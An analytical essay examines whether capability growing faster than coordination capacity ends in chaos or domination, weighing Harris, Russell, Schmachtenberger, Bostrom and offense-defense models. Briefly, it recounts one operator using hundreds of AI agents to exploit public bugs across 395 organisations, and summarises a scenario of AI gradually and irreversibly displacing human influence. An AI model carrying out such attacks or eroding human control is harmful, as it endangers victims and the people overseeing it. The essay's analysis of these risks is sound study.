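# Capability Growth and Coordination Capacity: Does a Gap Between the Two Rates Lead to Domination or Chaos?

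## Two growth rates and two feared outcomes

Some writers on the long-term future of civilisation compare how fast people gain power to act on the world with how fast they gain the ability to act together. They argue that if power keeps growing faster, it will lead to one of two outcomes. Either nobody manages to restrain the harmful uses of that power and social order collapses, or somebody does restrain them, but needs so much control to do it that nobody else can ever take that control back. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the argument in recent years, but it is at least a century old and does not depend on any one technology.

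In this report, *capability* means the power of people, groups or machines to change the world, for good or harm, so a vaccine factory and a missile both count. *Coordination capacity* is the ability of many actors to agree on a course, keep to it and enforce it. A signed fishing treaty is evidence of this capacity only if the fleets obey it. *Chaos* means that harmful uses of capability go unrestrained and social order breaks down permanently, so a civil war that ends does not count. *Domination* means that one actor or a small group holds control that nobody else can check or remove, so a strong government that can still lose an election does not count. Any other lasting condition is a *middle outcome*. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide range of starting points lead to chaos or domination in the long run.

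### Harris's two axes

Tristan Harris (2025) states the two fears plainly in *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk from April 2025. Harris is a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. He describes AI's power moving along two axes. Along the first, "Let It Rip", the power spreads to individuals, businesses and developing countries as developers open-source their models, governments deregulate, and every sixteen-year-old can download the latest system. Harris expects floods of deepfakes, more fraud, easier attacks on critical infrastructure and new dangers from people misusing biology, and he calls the probable result chaos. Along the second, "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or a state hold the technology under heavy regulation. Here he fears an unprecedented concentration of wealth and power, with surveillance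 on a similar scale, and he calls the probable result dystopia. He recommends a narrow path between the two, on which "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level".

This describes two directions of policy but contains no model. Harris says that AI's power is growing exponentially, but gives no rate for responsibility, no rule that turns a position on the axes into an outcome, and no reason why the safe path should be narrow rather than broad. Using two axes is also a little odd because, unlike the two ends of a line, they allow a world to be far along both at once, with dangerous models circulating among the public and stronger ones held by a few firms. Such a world could presumably suffer from both problems. The concrete steps in the talk are modest, such as product liability for AI developers and protection for whistleblowers, and it is hard to tell from them how much responsibility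 would match a given level of power. Harris adds that the scheme assumes somebody can control AI, and doubts that anybody reliably can.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had described much the same pair of dangers a century earlier in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). He argued that science had given communities more power to indulge their collective passions without giving anyone more self-control or kindliness. The essay ends with a choice between the collapse of civilisation and world-wide domination by one group, "say the United States".

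### Level, rate and ratio

In arguments of this kind, it is easy to confuse a quantity's *level* (how much of it there is now), its *growth rate* (the percentage it gains in a year), and its *ratio* to another quantity. The ratio that matters here is capability divided by coordination capacity.

Suppose somebody could measure capability and coordination capacity on an index, and both stand at 100 today. Capability grows by 3 per cent a year and coordination capacity by 1 per cent.

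| Year | Capability | Coordination capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 438 | 164 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1,922 | 270 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 36,936 | 732 | 50.5 |

The ratio increases by a factor of 1.03/1.01, or about 1.02, each year, so it doubles roughly every 35 years, passes 18,000 after five centuries, and grows without limit.

Coordination capacity never falls in this example, and after two centuries it has grown more than sevenfold, so better courts and more treaties are not evidence against the argument. A head start does not help much. If coordination capacity begins at 1,000, ten times the level of capability, capability still overtakes it after about 117 years. Changing the growth rates would help. If both were 3 per cent, the ratio of capability to coordination capacity would stay at its starting value.

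On the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026, Harris cited an analysis by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to which about 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI more powerful as into making it safe or understandable. This ratio compares two levels of spending at one moment, but it is easily mistaken for a trend. It will stay the same if both budgets double every year, and it is already falling if safety budgets are growing faster. Showing a widening gap would require the same figure for at least two dates, and even then the figures would measure money, which is an input to capability and coordination rather than either of them.

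The arithmetic also doesn't show what happens to a society when the ratio reaches 7 or 50. Concluding that a growing ratio leads to chaos requires another premise, perhaps that restraint fails above some threshold or that the yearly chance of catastrophe rises with the ratio. Either premise might be true, but both are claims about how societies work, and compound growth does not support them.

### States that last

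The terms for where a civilisation ends up come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An *attractor* is a state that a system approaches from nearby states and returns to after small disturbances, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. If two hollows lie side by side, the ridge between them separates their basins, so a marble released just left of the ridge ends up in the left-hand hollow. An *absorbing state* is one that the system never leaves after entering it, such as human extinction. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year of entering a bad absorbing state, given that the system has not already entered one.

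People outside mathematics use these words more loosely. Daniel Schmachtenberger (2022) uses "attractor" to mean little more than a likely outcome in *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*, where the two feared outcomes are chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control. This looseness matters because a big enough shock can knock a system out of an attractor, as a hard kick to a bowl can knock out the marble inside, but no shock can get a system out of an absorbing state. A regime that survives ordinary unrest might still fall to a lost war or a quarrel over the succession.

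In his essay, Russell predicts that a world government will come only by force and will at first be cruel and despotic. After the first half-dozen revolts had failed, however, the defeated would give up hope, and the rulers would feel secure and grow "less tyrannical and less energetic". In time a more thorough democracy than any that existed in 1924 might become possible. Since the rulers would soften without anyone removing them, domination might be temporary, and Russell can call it "the only solid hope" without contradiction. He was uneasy with the thought, though, and in the last sentence he brings up the sterility of the Roman Empire and wonders whether collapse would be preferable after all. Anyone who argues for convergence has to explain why rulers whom nobody can remove, or their successors, would not relax in this way.

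*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent scenario that offers a different test of the definitions. AI gradually displaces people from work, government and culture, without a takeover or a coordinated bid for power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation to run. Once machines do the work more competitively, decision-makers who keep people involved lose out to those who do not, and the result is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

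This scenario is not domination, because no person or small group need hold control at the end of it. One could stretch the term and count the AI systems as the ruling group, but they need not act as a group. It is not chaos either, since the factories run and the courts may well still operate. By the definitions it is a middle outcome, yet Kulveit and colleagues call it an existential catastrophe, so a middle outcome is not necessarily a good one. Finding a stable middle outcome that could be reached from a wide range of starting points would refute convergence, but that outcome might still be bad.

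### Institutions that count twice

Capability and coordination capacity look distinct on paper. Real institutions are harder to sort.

A census lets a government allocate parliamentary seats and vaccines by an agreed rule, but it also helps the government find conscripts or members of a minority it means to deport. A police database helps officers enforce laws a legislature has passed, and gives anyone with access to it some power over everyone listed. A military alliance is coordination capacity by definition, because its members have agreed on a course and bound themselves to keep to it, but to a neighboring country outside the alliance it amounts to a larger army. A payment network lets millions of strangers keep their promises to pay one another. It moves a fraudster's money just as quickly, and its operators can cut off a person or a whole country.

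Russell had noticed the same thing about the telegraph. Before it, ambassadors often had to act without waiting for orders, and emperors left their provinces to governors whom they could control only through civil war. The telegraph and telephone then carried orders out from the centre, and railways and steamers carried troops to enforce them. Russell proposed measuring the *intensity of organisation*, which is the share of a person's acts that the orders or advice of some group determine, averaged over the community. A nation of obedient subjects would score high on this measure. Russell also wanted a separate measure of how democratic or oligarchic each organisation was, which was needed because the essay also holds that groups were becoming "more docile to leaders" as they became better organised.

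The alliance also raises the question of whose coordination to count. Russell's main complaint about industrial society was that its organisation was almost wholly national, with science and industry strong enough to organise economies within countries but not across borders. Under those conditions, every country can get better at acting together while humanity gets worse at it, because better organised rivals have more to fight with. A single index of coordination capacity would not show this.

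Coordination also increases capability. Harris compares AI to the Manhattan Project, in which around 50 scientists of Nobel calibre produced the atomic bomb in about five years. Few additions to human power have depended so heavily on people following a common plan.

The table presents its two rates, 3 per cent and 1 per cent, as if each could change without affecting the other. If one invention affects both capability and coordination, or if either affects the other, the rates are *coupled*, and a change in capability growth will also change coordination growth. The effect of coupling on the gap is not obvious in advance. It might close the gap, since faster invention would also speed up coordination. It might widen the gap if the new coordination mostly goes into arming rivals. It might also narrow the gap while making domination more likely, if the extra coordination takes the form of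 databases that only a ruler can search. Forecasting the gap by extending the two past trends separately assumes that coupling does not matter, which is a strong assumption for inventions such as the census and the telegraph.

### What convergence adds

Much of the evidence people offer for convergence supports only a weaker claim, such as that chaos and domination are both possible. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it leaves open whether some other condition could also last.

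A forecast for this century is also distinct from convergence. Someone could put the chance of chaos or domination by 2100 at one half and still reject convergence, because they expect the danger to pass once the world has learned to handle a few especially dangerous technologies. Someone else could accept convergence but expect it to take five thousand years. Harris makes a forecast in his talk. He calls the two bad outcomes "probable", distinguishes "inevitable" from "difficult", and cites the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as cases in which countries left a path that had looked fixed. He also recommends a narrow path, so he evidently thinks a middle outcome is within reach. On The Great Simplification, he touched on an idea closer to convergence, that we see no other civilisations in the sky because each developed technology too powerful for it to govern.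 But the speakers treat this as a test that humanity might still pass.

People most often confuse convergence with the weaker claim that institutions lag behind technology. The American sociologist William Ogburn gave this claim its best-known form in 1922 and called it cultural lag. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, the idea is that interdependent parts of a culture change at unequal rates, usually starting with an invention, and a period of maladjustment follows while the rest adapts. Critics have found the idea imprecise, and Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, faults it for being ambiguous, relying on selective cases and being hard to measure.

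Even if Ogburn was right, a lag of fixed length does not make the ratio of capability to coordination capacity grow without limit. He estimated that American forestry policy had adjusted at least 25 years late. Suppose capability grows by 3 per cent a year and coordination capacity always matches the level capability had reached 25 years earlier. The ratio is then 1.03 to the power of 25, or about 2.1. Coordination is always behind, perhaps with terrible consequences, but the ratio stays constant because both grow at the same rate.

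The ratio can keep growing as it does in the table only if the lag lengthens. In year 100 of that example, coordination capacity has only reached the level that capability had in year 34, so it is 66 years behind. By year 200 it is 133 years behind. The familiar remark that the law is always behind technology is equally consistent with a constant lag and a lengthening one, but only a lengthening lag produces the growing ratio that the argument for convergence depends on.

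## The argument that a widening gap ends in chaos

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of The Consilience Project, which tries to improve public reasoning, believes that civilisation will destroy itself unless people stop competing at one another's expense. He explained why in August 2019 on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP7 Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Evolution of Technology*, an interview with Jim Rutt, a former corporate executive who has spent years studying complex systems. Sustainable Human's *How Not to Go Extinct* quotes a short version of his conclusion: "Rivalrous dynamics multiplied by exponential tech self terminate." His argument in the podcast's *Transcript of Episode 7* is roughly as follows.

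1. People, companies and countries compete in ways that can benefit them at the expense of outsiders or of shared resources.
2. When one of them gains an advantage from a new technology, the others copy and improve it, so everyone's power ratchets up.
3. The harm they do grows with their power.
4. The world that absorbs the harm is finite.
5. Nobody can stop the technology.

He concludes that the harm will eventually exceed what the world can bear. The only way to avoid this, he argues, is an "anti-rivalrous" society, in which one person's gain makes everyone else better off.

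The logic works if "grows" in premise 3 means exponential growth without limit. For example, if the harm done each year is now 1 per cent of what the world can absorb and rises by 3 per cent a year, it will reach the maximum the world can absorb in about 156 years. Coordination capacity has no growth rate in this argument, which assumes that rivals coordinate badly (premise 1) and will continue to do so (premise 5).

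### Lions and gazelles

Schmachtenberger explains the danger by contrasting technology with evolution. Mutations occur in lions and gazelles at similar rates. If some lions become faster, they catch the slower gazelles, but the faster gazelles survive and breed, and the next generation is faster too, so neither species gets far ahead. Technology spreads through ideas rather than genes, so one group can improve a great deal while everything around it stays the same. He compares this to lions becoming a thousand times faster before gazelles can adapt. The lions would eat all the gazelles and then die out themselves.

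He sees the same imbalance among humans. The most dangerous lion is perhaps twice as dangerous as the median lion, but a president with a nuclear arsenal can kill billions of times more people than an ordinary citizen.

The comparison works fairly well for what people do to other species. Fish can't invent a defence against trawlers, and Rutt mentions an estimate that domesticated birds make up 70 per cent of the biomass of all birds. It works less well between human rivals, because they can copy each other. If everybody copies every advantage (premise 2), no army stays a thousand times ahead of the others for long. Much of the balance returns, although both sides are now better armed.

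### Rivalry and copying

Premise 1 is hard to deny, partly because so little is needed to make it true. Schmachtenberger counts a game as rivalrous if the winner merely reserves the right to win by making someone else lose. By that definition, two bakers on the same street are in a rivalrous game. The important question is whether rules can limit the harmful moves.

He has given good examples of such rules himself. On The Great Simplification in 2024, he described the Sabbath as the solution to a *multipolar trap*, his term for a situation in which everyone has to do something harmful because those who don't will lose to those who do. If some people work on the day of rest, they get ahead, and soon everyone must work every day. Banning work that day on pain of death removes that pressure. He also said that when peoples of the Pacific Northwest acquired better fishing hooks and longer lines,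 they had rules to spend less time fishing rather than catch more fish.

He replies in the Jim Rutt Show interview that restraint loses in the long run. Cultures that put less into their armies and more into the arts "just got slaughtered by the warring cultures". This is a serious point wherever restraint weakens a group militarily. But restraint can also hold a group together. The Sabbath is still kept today, though most of the empires that conquered the people who kept it are gone.

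Recent evidence supports premise 2. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe a single operator who used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server in August 2026. The agents wrote attacks for two bugs that had become public four days earlier. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap model that anyone can download. The newsletter belongs to a venture capital firm, so its wider conclusions deserve some caution, but the episode does show one person with a great deal of power.

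But people also copy defences and ways of organising. Schmachtenberger's definition of technology explicitly includes language and "coordination tech", so by premise 2 accounting standards and courts should spread and improve as weapons do, and coordination capacity should ratchet up as well. He answers that each advance in coordination has so far gone into beating some outside group. That has often been true, but the campaign that eradicated smallpox had American and Soviet support in the middle of the Cold War, and it fought a disease rather than another group.

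### Does harm grow with power?

Whether Premise 3 holds depends on what happens when attackers and defenders grow stronger together. The premise sounds obvious because a bigger bomb kills more people, but greater power also helps people build shelters and develop vaccines. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this directly in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

One of their models concerns *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these values.

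| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, but later helps the defender, who is running out of flaws to fix. An attacker who works twice as hard as the defender does better midway, with five of the ten flaws still usable when the defender has found the other five, but has none left once the defender has found all ten.

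Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line, and the attacker can mass troops at one of them. A large enough defending army fills every gap, because troops can usefully crowd together only up to a point. They suggest that with much larger forces on both sides in 1944, Germany could have held each of the beaches where it thought the Allies might land.

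The pattern appears whenever a defender can stop an attack at any point it fully covers and has enough defences to cover every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose an attacker fires missiles at a ship and the defender fires an equal number of interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, then on average one hits when each side fires ten, and a hundred hit when each side fires a thousand. The defender can't simply add more interceptors, because they get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, which is unfortunate, because those are among the cases that worry Schmachtenberger most.

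Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. It might still be true that attackers keep gaining in at least one important field, however much both sides invest, and one such field might be enough for a disaster. But someone would have to show this field by field. Even if the attackers' advantage keeps growing, harm need not grow steadily with it. In the model of two armed states in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, outcomes are worst at a moderate offensive advantage, when states spend heavily on arms and still fight large wars. At a high advantage, war is more likely but tends to be shorter and smaller.

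Firefox has recently provided a rough test of the zero-day model. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, a weaker model had led to 22 such fixes. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could find them all. If so, N is a fixed number and Firefox is moving down the table. However, new code adds new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can patch quickly and get the patches to users.

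Many organisations, including plenty of schools, are slow to adopt new defences, which is the subject of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). They can stay in the dangerous middle of the table while a browser maker reaches the end. Even reaching the end doesn't guarantee safety. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers use AI partly to wear down the defender's own AI, so a bigger defence gives them more to wear down and an early defensive advantage can shrink. In the model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender with unlimited funds can always deter attack but may find it cheaper to tolerate some attacks.

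The overall effect so far is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its effect on their frequency is unknown. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

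### A finite world and unstoppable technology

The offence and defence models do not cover harms such as pollution and overfishing, which involve no attacker. Here the argument relies more on premise 4, which is plainly true. But a finite world can support growing power if the damage done per unit of power falls fast enough. If power grows by 3 per cent a year and damage per unit falls by 4 per cent, total damage falls by about 1 per cent a year.

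Schmachtenberger's reply is the *rebound effect*. When people use energy more efficiently, it becomes cheaper, they find new uses for it, and total consumption can rise. This is a good reason to distrust efficiency as a remedy on its own, but a ban can't rebound in the same way. In the 2024 conversation, Schmachtenberger used leaded petrol as an example of narrow progress, because it stopped engines knocking but poisoned people on a huge scale. Governments have since removed it from ordinary road fuel everywhere. The poisoning lasted for decades, which is a terrible record, but it did not keep growing until the world could no longer bear it.

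The same case counts against a broad reading of premise 5. Governments have stopped particular technologies, even if technology as a whole may be unstoppable, and a civilisation need only stop or contain the ones that could destroy it. Schmachtenberger thinks rivalry makes even this hopeless for the technologies that matter most. He cites Elon Musk, who had more or less given up on preventing the danger from AI after years of warning about it. One powerful man's discouragement is evidence that the task is hard, but only weak evidence that it is impossible.

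### Rutt's challenge

In the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt offered him the obvious alternative, that ordinary democratic government might be enough if people repaired it. Rutt said this was not necessarily his own belief. Americans could break the link between money and politics, by constitutional amendment if necessary. Governments could price *externalities*, the costs that a business imposes on others without paying for them. Rutt suggested a carbon tax of $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year for 15 years to $200, and a 200 per cent tax on advertising. He also mentioned the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed shared resources successfully inside a competitive economy.

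Schmachtenberger called this "formally impossible". He began with unregulated markets, which fall into multipolar traps. Rutt pointed out that he was not defending unregulated markets, and the discussion moved to governments.

Schmachtenberger said that a law works only if somebody can enforce it. Competition discourages countries from acting alone, because one that taxes carbon loses business to one that doesn't. A world authority can't force a nuclear-armed state to obey, since it would have to invade. Soon it may be unable to force individuals either. He imagined somebody with a biological weapon rigged to go off if the police move in.

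Rutt answered the point about trade by proposing a carbon tariff, a charge on imports from countries without a carbon tax. Schmachtenberger replied that Brazil or Russia would keep buying from China, and that the countries with tariffs would fall behind and their voters would demand repeal. In 2023 the European Union, whose 27 members compete with one another, adopted a charge of this kind on imports such as steel and cement. The policy is therefore not formally impossible, though the members may yet abandon it.

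Schmachtenberger argued that within a country, "economics is deeper than law". The businesses that a law hurts will fund its opponents, hide the money and threaten to move abroad. Campaign finance reform needs the votes of politicians who depend on campaign finance. Rutt cited the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have a little at stake. This argument explains why bad rules survive for so long, but not how rules against rich industries sometimes pass.

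The word "formally" suggests a proof, but Schmachtenberger doesn't give one. The closest he comes is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. That result holds for a game played once, but suppose the players meet repeatedly. Each earns 3 points a round while both cooperate and 1 point a round after cooperation breaks down. A player who betrays a cooperating partner earns 5 in that round. Betrayal therefore gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can last without an enforcer as long as both players value the next round at least half as much as this one.

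Schmachtenberger could fairly respond that if one player betrays the others by releasing an engineered plague, there may be no next round. That is his best case, but it covers far fewer situations than he claims, since carbon taxes, advertising and campaign money are all games with many rounds.

He never mentions Ostrom by name again, but he does say that in a tribe of up to about 150 people, everyone can see what everyone else is doing, so people don't gain by cheating. This comes close to explaining why small commons can work, and it leaves open how far better monitoring could make them work in larger groups.

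His own remedy is also hard to reconcile with the word "impossible". He proposes that a small group build a society without private property or secrets, in which nobody has a reason to lie. It would solve problems so much better than its neighbours that they would come to depend on it and then copy its methods. But this group would have to start among the same rich and armed rivals who supposedly defeat every reform. If it could survive them, then some forms of coordination can grow despite rivalry, and it is unclear why a carbon treaty could not be one of them.

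### A decade of doublings

Shovelain and Turchin quantify a similar fear in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft from November 2018. They assume that every person or organisation with access to a dangerous technology has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe each year. With 100 such agents and a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, the total risk is about 10 per cent after a century and 95 per cent after 3,000 years. They then let the number of agents double about every two years as the technology gets cheaper, a pattern modelled on computer chips. The chance of catastrophe now rises from negligible to almost certain in about five doublings, a period they call a "dangerous decade". Cutting the risk from each agent tenfold delays this by only five years.

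Their table gives a 37 per cent chance that the catastrophe will have happened by 2026 and a 98.7 per cent chance by 2030, though the years are "for illustration only". No such catastrophe had happened by December 2026, which is unsurprising if the chance was 37 per cent. Survival past 2030 would count heavily against these numbers. In a faster version, where each agent also becomes more dangerous over time, catastrophe was certain before the end of 2022, and it did not happen. Different starting values would move either curve to other years, so this failure counts more against the chosen numbers than against the idea.

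The formula is a bigger problem. It multiplies the current number of agents by all the years that have passed, as if there had been thousands of agents from the start. In a note left in the draft, a co-author asks why they can't do this. They can't because the earlier years had fewer agents and so less risk. The formula also makes the number of agents grow 2.7-fold every two years instead of doubling. With both errors corrected and the other values unchanged, the risk is about 0.7 per cent by 2026 and 3 per cent by 2030, and reaches 95 per cent around 2043. Rising from 1 to 95 per cent takes eight doublings of the number of agents, or about 16 years.

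So the calculation still produces a fairly sudden rise, as long as the risk from each agent never falls. It leaves out defences, policing and licensing, and so in effect treats coordination capacity as having no effect. If the risk per agent halved whenever the number of agents doubled, the yearly risk would stay level. The draft's example of sudden growth is the computer virus, which went from a curiosity to a million new pieces of malicious software a day, but people still use computers because the defences grew too.

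Turchin later posted the draft online and wrote in a note that work on it had stopped in 2018. He added that he now considered AI and warfare with billions of drones the larger dangers, but still believed that accumulated risk grows faster than exponentially.

### Collapse without enemies

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that rivalry was one source of catastrophe, and that another was people replacing things that repair themselves, such as forests, with things that don't, such as houses. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim matches rivalry with Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some future technology devastates civilisation by default, and develops the second source into a hypothesis of his own. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

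He starts by calculating how the risk of failure grows with the number of parts a system needs. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and the system needs all of them, a system of ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing that year. With a hundred parts, the chance is 63 per cent. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, chip factories and remote servers, and its neighbours depend on the same ones.

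In this argument, chaos doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Companies cut spare capacity because it costs money. The worst a company can suffer is its own collapse, so it has little reason to pay to protect everyone else from the effects. The danger is greater when companies don't know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Manheim argues that moderate care can even add to the danger, because when failures are rare, people build larger and more tangled systems before anything goes wrong.

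If each of the hundred parts has an independent backup with the same failure rate, the yearly risk drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. People can easily be wrong about whether backups are independent, as the pigment factory shows. Still, a shortage of metallic paint is very far from the end of social order. Manheim's argument requires failures to spread between vital systems, and simpler replacements to be out of reach when they do.

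He says the hypothesis fails if new technology comes to favour robustness in every critical system, if resources become so abundant that robustness takes only a small share of them, or if people get good at finding weaknesses before they cause trouble. He treats the assumption that people will not get good at this as especially important. The Firefox repairs are a small piece of evidence against that assumption, since the AI found hundreds of hidden faults in a mature program within months. It would be harder for similar tools to find the one factory on which an entire industry depends, because the relevant facts are in the private records of thousands of companies.

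### Where "inevitable" comes from

Someone could accept that groups are rivals, that they copy one another's inventions and that the Earth is finite, and still expect civilisation to last. Schmachtenberger's conclusion that collapse is inevitable also relies on premises 3 and 5, and on the premise that no institution can restrain rivals while they remain rivals, which he states only when Rutt presses him.

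Premise 3 has to hold without limit in at least one field that could bring down civilisation, and pathogens are a more plausible candidate than software or invasions. Premise 5 has to cover that same field, so showing that people can't stop technology in general is not enough. The claim about institutions has to hold permanently. Schmachtenberger supports it by describing real and sometimes severe obstacles, but doesn't show that coordination capacity must always grow too slowly to overcome them.

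## The argument that preventing chaos ends in domination

The second half of the case for convergence is that people can escape chaos only by creating rulers whom nobody can later remove. Even if Schmachtenberger is wrong and people can build an institution strong enough to stop anyone from destroying civilisation, its officers would have to detect plots anywhere in the world and overrule any government that refused to let them look. They could use the same powers to stop any plot against themselves.

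To establish that preventing chaos ends in domination, the argument must show that every weaker form of restraint is inadequate and that whoever supplies the strong form will remain permanently beyond everyone else's control. The fact that strong governments are dangerous is not enough to show this.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case that civilisation may need such powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks they have avoided black ones through luck rather than careful policy.

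Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could close the physics departments, but out-of-work physicists would work out why. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. In his optimistic version, police raid homes and execute offenders on the spot, and many cities are still lost. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

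The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
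- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one for chaos. A world that lost more than a billion people might still recover within a century, so the hypothesis could be true even if civilisation were never at risk of permanent collapse. Bostrom chose this threshold because a disaster of that size would already be bad enough to justify drastic prevention.

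He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | Example | Who causes the damage | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Individuals or small groups | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| 2a | A nuclear power that strikes first survives almost unharmed | A few powerful states | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than expected | Millions of people, each doing slight harm for a small gain | Rules that every country enforces |
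| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | More caution before the first use |

Only Type 1 clearly calls for watching everyone all the time. Polluters do their damage slowly, so governments can punish them afterwards. Better domestic surveillance might even make a first strike more likely, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

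### Why the policing would have to be nearly perfect

Bostrom looks for gentler solutions and finds only partial ones. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones gains time, but doesn't solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

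That last figure is so low because it is uncertain how destructive the technology will be. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people today. Suppose there are 10,000, and that the number of successful attackers needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from one to 10,000 (one to ten, ten to 100, and so on). Halving the number of would-be attackers then cuts the risk by about 7.5 per cent. If police stop 99 out of every 100, 100 still get through and the risk only halves. If they stop 999 out of every 1,000, a quarter of the risk remains.

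So ordinary good policing is not enough, and Bostrom describes a system that might be. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything they record to AI systems. If the systems detect something suspicious, a human officer looks at the video and can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that, at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

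He also considers locking up anyone who seems more than 1 per cent likely to destroy a city, which could mean imprisoning about 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, that is only about 100 innocent people per million, far below the imprisonment rate of most countries. The bigger difficulty is identifying whom to imprison. A test would have to pick out people who are 10,000 times as likely as average to attempt mass murder, and psychologists have no test that comes close.

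Preventing a plague that could kill billions after a single release would require every country to take part in surveillance, including those whose constitutions protect privacy. The first use might come only days or even hours after the discovery, so the surveillance system would have to exist beforehand. Bostrom suggests building it and leaving it mostly switched off, and admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

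His conclusion is more conditional than the freedom tags suggest. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. If it is true, he argues, only much stronger policing and global governance together would give civilisation a general ability to protect itself. He counts this as one reason to build them but does not say whether the reasons against are stronger. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order rather than letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

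### Strong restraint and unchecked power

Even if the world needs the Panopticon, domination does not automatically follow. A prison governor has nearly complete control over the inmates but can still be dismissed. An argument that preventing chaos ends in domination therefore has to show that gaining power over plotters also makes a ruler impossible to dismiss.

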